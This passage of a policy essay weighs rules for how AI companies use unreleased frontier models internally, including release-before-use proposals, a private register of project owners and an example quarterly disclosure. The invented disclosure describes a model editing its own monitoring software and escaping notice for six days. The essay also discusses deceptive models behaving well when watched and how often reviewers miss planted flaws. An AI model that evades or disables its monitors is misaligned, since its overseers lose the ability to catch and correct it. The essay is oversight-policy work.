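Other proposals would limit what companies may do with a new model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out principles for a law on frontier AI, including speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without people. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. An expert agency could extend the wait. Companies would also have to assess the risks each time they began using a new frontier model internally, and regulators could block internal uses they found unacceptable.

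Anthropic has started a voluntary version with a 14-day wait, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested an amendment in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). He proposed that a company should not be able to use a model to build its successor until the model has been public for at least 90 days. Companies could take as long as they liked to add safeguards before release. A week earlier, Brinton had proposed that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research. AI Futures Notes had suggested in the summer that models close to automating AI research should be released to the public before being used for any of that research.

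This would help with accountability because researchers, journalists and customers could try the model themselves for three months instead of depending entirely on the company's description. Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen otherwise. A public release takes a lot of work on filters, legal checks and customer features, none of which helps to build the next model, and each release may bring a political backlash. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel's figures from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness, in which Anthropic itself reportedly accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. If that trend continues, customers will matter less and less to the decision whether to release.

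The most serious objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. A determined user might get a model to help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a company whose safeguards are too weak for the public should not let the same model build a more powerful one. Patel adds that making a model safe for the public is only part of what the company must do before trusting it to build its successor.

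Patel's reply is convincing about a model that might pursue its own aims, since such a model would be most dangerous inside the company's training systems. It is less convincing about misuse. A model with no hidden aims that did whatever its users asked would be fairly safe with 40 vetted employees but very unsafe with millions of strangers, a few of whom want to poison a city. Patel's rule would force a company either to release that model despite the danger or to stop using it internally, where the company could have controlled it.

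On the same problem, AI Futures Notes tentatively favours quick release. It accepts that holding a model back reduces the risk of misuse over the following weeks or months, but finds the effect over several years less clear, because defenders also learn from public models and society is better prepared when it sees improvements one at a time. It puts the risk of catastrophe from models like Mythos at "quite low", and would have favoured releasing Mythos soon after training. Anyone who thinks that judgement is wrong for even one future model has a strong reason to reject a rule with no exceptions.

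A public model could also help rivals with their own AI research, since they could use it directly or train their own models on its answers. AI Futures Notes considers this possibly the biggest drawback. Patel would let companies release versions that refuse to do advanced AI research, but then the public's 90 days of testing would leave out the ability that matters most. Staff would probably have a version without the refusals, so outsiders would again be judging it by testing a different one.

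AdamYedidia was largely persuaded by Patel's essay but still doubts that 90 days without incident would be good evidence that a model is safe for AI research. That doubt is reasonable, because customers don't give a model a week alone with a company's training code, and a model capable of deceiving its developers might behave well as long as it had nothing to gain by misbehaving. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that problems appear when people use a model for the kind of work in question.

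The rule would also be hard to enforce, because it would still take inspectors with access to a company to find out whether it was secretly using a new model for research during the 90 days. Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's 14-day wait, during which the company decides for itself what counts as exempt safety work.

Patel's rule could also give governments more power than its supporters intend. AI Futures Notes lists two times the US government held back a model, by placing export controls on Claude Fable and restricting GPT-5.6. Under the rule, an official who delayed a release would also delay all research that used the model. Some people would welcome that, but whether to delay the research is a separate question from whether the release is safe for the public, and it may deserve a different answer.

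A compromise would be to keep Patel's default and allow exceptions. If a company wanted to use a model internally but thought it too dangerous to release, it would have to persuade a regulator and give independent evaluators the unrestricted model for the same 90 days. According to AI Futures Notes, limited releases lose most of the benefits of public ones, particularly in making society aware of what AI can do. The loss is smaller for accountability, because a good evaluator with the unrestricted model and the company's records can answer questions that ordinary users cannot, such as who approved the work and what the model did on a given day.

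### A named owner for every project

Charnock and colleagues let each company decide who writes its reports, since companies differ so much in structure. This is sensible for reports, but an outsider still needs someone to ask. Every confidential project should therefore have a named owner, whatever their title, who can stop the work without asking permission and must explain it to the people entitled to ask. This extends the proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues that companies name a person for each consequential decision.

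The company would keep a private register of projects and their owners, which its board, auditors and embedded evaluators could read. Most entries would be short. A camera project, for example, would need an owner, a sentence about its purpose and a note that it poses no unusual risk to outsiders. A project in which an unreleased model works on the training code would need the full set of answers. The register would also include projects with confidential customers, so it would cover cases like Maven that a report about internal models would leave out.

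The register need not reveal anything to competitors or thieves, because the public would not see it. A company could use code names, as long as the people entitled to read the register could find out what they meant. The names of the owners listed in it should also stay private in most cases, since a public list would help spies choose targets and might expose people to harassment.

A company could leave a project out of the register. To make this harder, it could require a project number from the register for every large job run on its chips, and an auditor could then compare the register with the job records. This would make a frontier model hard to hide, but it would not catch a project that used few chips. A company could also appoint owners in name only. An evaluator should ask each owner whether they have ever stopped or changed the work, and ask the staff whether they would stop if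 the owner told them to.

To guard against scapegoating, the register should also record who can overrule the owner, and whether anyone has. If the chief executive orders the chief of disruption to restart a project, the chief executive should be the one to explain that decision.

### What the invented company could disclose

Under these proposals, the invented company would replace "explores new products" with something like this every quarter:

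> *Internal use of AI models, July to September.* The company uses a non-public AI model to write software for training its next model. The internal model is much better than the company's public models at long programming tasks and somewhat better at finding security flaws. It can work for up to 12 hours without human direction. Human experts review about 60% of its changes to the training software, and other AI models check the rest. The model has no internet access, and separate software monitors it. The company looks for attempts to avoid this monitoring and stops the work if it finds one. There was one attempt this quarter, but a reviewer at first dismissed the alert, and work continued for six days before the company stopped it. One executive is responsible for the project and has the power to stop it. Regulators and an outside evaluator have received a fuller report.

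Competitors would learn little from this, because Anthropic already says openly that its models write most of its code. The company would most want to cut the sentence about the reviewer. That sentence would not help a rival or a thief, so the only reason to remove it would be embarrassment.

The private report would cover the same subjects in enough detail for someone to check them:

| Subject | What regulators and evaluators would read |
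|---|---|
| Owner | The chief of disruption, by name, who can stop the project at any time. The head of research must approve any new access for the model. Only the chief executive can overrule either of them, and must tell the board's safety committee within a day |
| Model | Its relation to the public models, its full test results and the date when staff began using it |
| Work | The parts of the training software that the model can change, and the project's share of the company's research computing, which is 4% |
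| Human review | Experts read 1,860 of 3,100 changes. In a test, staff planted 50 deliberate flaws and reviewers found 31 |
| Safeguards | How the monitoring works, how staff tried to defeat it and which attempts succeeded |
| Access | 40 people know about the project, and 12 can see the relevant code |
| Incident | The model edited its monitoring software at night. Three people saw the alert, and one of them dismissed it as false. A random check six days later found the mistake. The full logs are attached |
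| Objections | One safety reviewer opposed restarting the work until experts could review every change. The chief of disruption disagreed and gave written reasons |
| Next change | The company plans to let the model start small training runs in November, and will send a new report before it does |

An evaluator could check the number of reviewed changes against the company's software records, and the share of computing against its chip records. The evaluator should look most closely at the test with planted flaws. Reviewers missed 19 of the 50, so even the 60% of changes that experts read may contain flaws, and the public summary doesn't indicate this. The evaluator should ask the company to add a sentence to the summary: "In a test, expert reviewers missed about four in ten deliberate flaws." The company might object that this would tell a misbehaving model how likely it was to escape detection.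 That is a reasonable concern about the exact figure, so the sentence could say "a substantial share" and leave the number in the private report.
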